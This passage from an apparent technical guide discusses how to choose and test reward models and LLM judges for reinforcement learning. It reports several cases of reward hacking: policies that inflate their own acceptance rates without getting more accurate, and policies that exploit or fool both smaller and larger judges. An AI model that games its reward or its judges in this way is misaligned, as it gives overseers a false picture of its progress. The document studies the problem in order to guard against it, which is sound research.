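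Filtering data with a reward model needs more care, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts. If a team sorts 100,000 example answers to different prompts by score and keeps the top quarter, it may end up selecting prompts that get high scores instead of good answers. It is safer to collect several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

A policy can also choose among its own answers without running a second model. The larger models in Song and colleagues' tests did this successfully in mathematics. *Kimi K2* reports a similar kind of gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where using several attempts and an "internal verifier" raised the score from 65.8% to 71.6%. Moonshot doesn't say whether that verifier is a separate model.

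Having a model choose among its own answers is probably least useful after it has been trained on its own judgments, because it already tends to produce answers that it scores highly, and choosing again by the same standard can't correct errors in those judgments. If the data include other models' answers, a bias toward its own could also skew which answers it keeps.

### An independent measure of progress

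The best-of-eight example also shows why the judge that measures progress must not supply the reward. The correlation is 0.7 when quality and the judge's error have the same standard deviation, here 10 points. If the judge scores on the same 100-point scale as quality, the answer it picks from eight will score 80 on average, but its true quality will average only 70. Half of the apparent gain is error, because the judge tends to pick answers that it overrates.

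A second judge with unrelated errors would score the same answers 70 on average, because its errors did not affect which answers were chosen. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times. If the second judge also supplied rewards, the policy would learn to exploit its mistakes too, which would inflate that judge's scores in the same way.

The separate reward model's errors have to be unrelated to the policy's, and using a different model doesn't guarantee that. Zhou trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy on its own verdicts about mathematics answers, in five runs. In three of them, the share of answers that the policy accepted rose from 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. Zhou then used a separate Qwen model to judge the answers from two of those three runs. Qwen accepted about 35% of the wrong answers that the policy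 gave before training, and more than 60% of those it gave afterwards.

A different method of checking did work. Zhou had the Qwen model solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then compared the two results. When this check supplied the reward, it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. Its pass rate stayed almost identical to the true accuracy, so the scores correctly showed that the policy wasn't getting better at mathematics.

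Liu and colleagues found that a judge used to measure progress can fail even if it never scores a rollout during training. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label data for smaller judges, trained policies against those judges, and then scored the policies with the large model. When the smaller judges gave only a score, the large model's scores fell while training rewards kept rising, which showed that the policies were exploiting the smaller judges. But policies trained against smaller judges that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning fooled the large model too. It is therefore safer to measure progress with a model that didn't teach the training judge.

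Testing a policy on held-out prompts doesn't show whether the judge is right if the same judge supplied the training rewards. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracks progress this way. Its results can show that the policy hasn't just memorised its training prompts, but the paper acknowledges that it has no independent check on the judge's reliability.

An independent measure doesn't have to cost much. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a software agent that compares its own successful attempts at a task to decide which shows better debugging. Every ten steps, the team had Kimi K2.5 judge 200 of the same comparisons. Its agreement with the agent was generally around 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat late in training. Without the outside judge, the team wouldn't have known about the decline, though it may not have mattered, since the agent kept improving on tests of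 its code.

The need for a separate measure to check the rewards is the weakest argument for a separate reward model, because a commercial model, a set of problems with known answers or a group of people could serve instead. A team can use the policy to produce all the rewards and spend a small part of its budget on checking them.

### Testing a judge before training on it

A team should test whichever judge it chooses on the current policy's answers. Zhang and colleagues provide a useful set of tests, which a team can run in order from least to most resource-intensive.

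1. **Ties.** Have the judge score groups of eight rollouts, then count how many pairs get the same reward and how many groups get one reward throughout. If six rollouts score 0.8 and the others 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%.
2. **Stability.** Repeat each judgement five times, then try stricter and more lenient instructions. Verdicts that keep changing are mostly noise.
3. **Accuracy.** Compare the verdicts with people's, or with a majority vote of stronger models. Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, because a judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most answers are good.
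4. **Reasons.** If the judge writes a critique, check that it supports the verdict.
5. **A short training run.** Train a small policy with the judge and have a stronger model that took no part in training grade the result.

The last test is necessary because the others can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, the judge was less accurate in all four settings. Yet training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings led to fewer ties. Many of these differences were only a point or two, so a team would need repeated runs to confirm them.

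Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. In that format, a 3-billion-parameter judge matched or slightly outperformed the 20-billion-parameter one, so a team should try changing the prompt before paying for a larger judge.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve policies less, and it recommends testing on prompts like those used in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicted results after PPO better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation with those results was only 0.37.

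A team that edits an existing reward model can forecast the effect before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, score the current policy's answers with the old and new reward models. For a feature $f$ of the answers, such as length, the predicted change is

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

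where $\Delta r$ is the change in an answer's reward, the covariance is among answers to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. Suppose four answers have 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and the edit changes their rewards by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −25, so the policy should start writing shorter answers.

In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes on which it was consistent across starting policies. It also ranked edits well by how much they would widen the gap between the training reward and stronger judges' scores, but only for about 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for artificial edits, though it held for three real upgrades. A self-judging policy can't use this method in the same way, because editing its judge also changes the policy.

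### Which judge for which job

The table is a reasonable starting point for common situations. Wherever the policy scores its own outputs, the team should also keep a separate measure that it never uses as a reward.

| Policy | Task | Scoring volume | Human data | Arrangement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Open-ended, no rubrics | Moderate | Little | Stronger separate generative model | Mostly reasoning; in experiments, better judges were harder to fool but accuracy barely rose |
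| Weak | Questions with their own rubrics | Moderate | Detailed rubrics | The policy itself | Experiment: *Grad2Reward* |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | General requests | Moderate | Large preference dataset | Current policy, with practice at judging | Experiment: URPO, from one group |
| Strongest available | Open-ended | High | Some preferences and rubrics | Current policy, plus small separate models for narrow checks | Reasoning, and Moonshot's practice with Kimi K2 |
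| Any | One narrow yes-or-no check | Very high | A few hundred labelled answers | Small separate scalar model | Experiment: Xie and colleagues |
| Strong | Fiction and other matters of taste | Moderate | Thousands of expert comparisons | Separate generative model | Experiment against a scalar model; reasoning against self-evaluation |
| Moderate or strong | Answers that a program can check | High | Answer key | Program for the answer, frozen copy of the policy for the reasoning | Experiment: *AudioRSI*, with a small gain |
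| Any | Choosing among finished answers | High | Preference data | Separate scalar model | Experiment for accuracy; reasoning for cost |
| Any | Filtering training data | High | Preference data | Separate scalar model, comparing answers to the same prompt | Reasoning |
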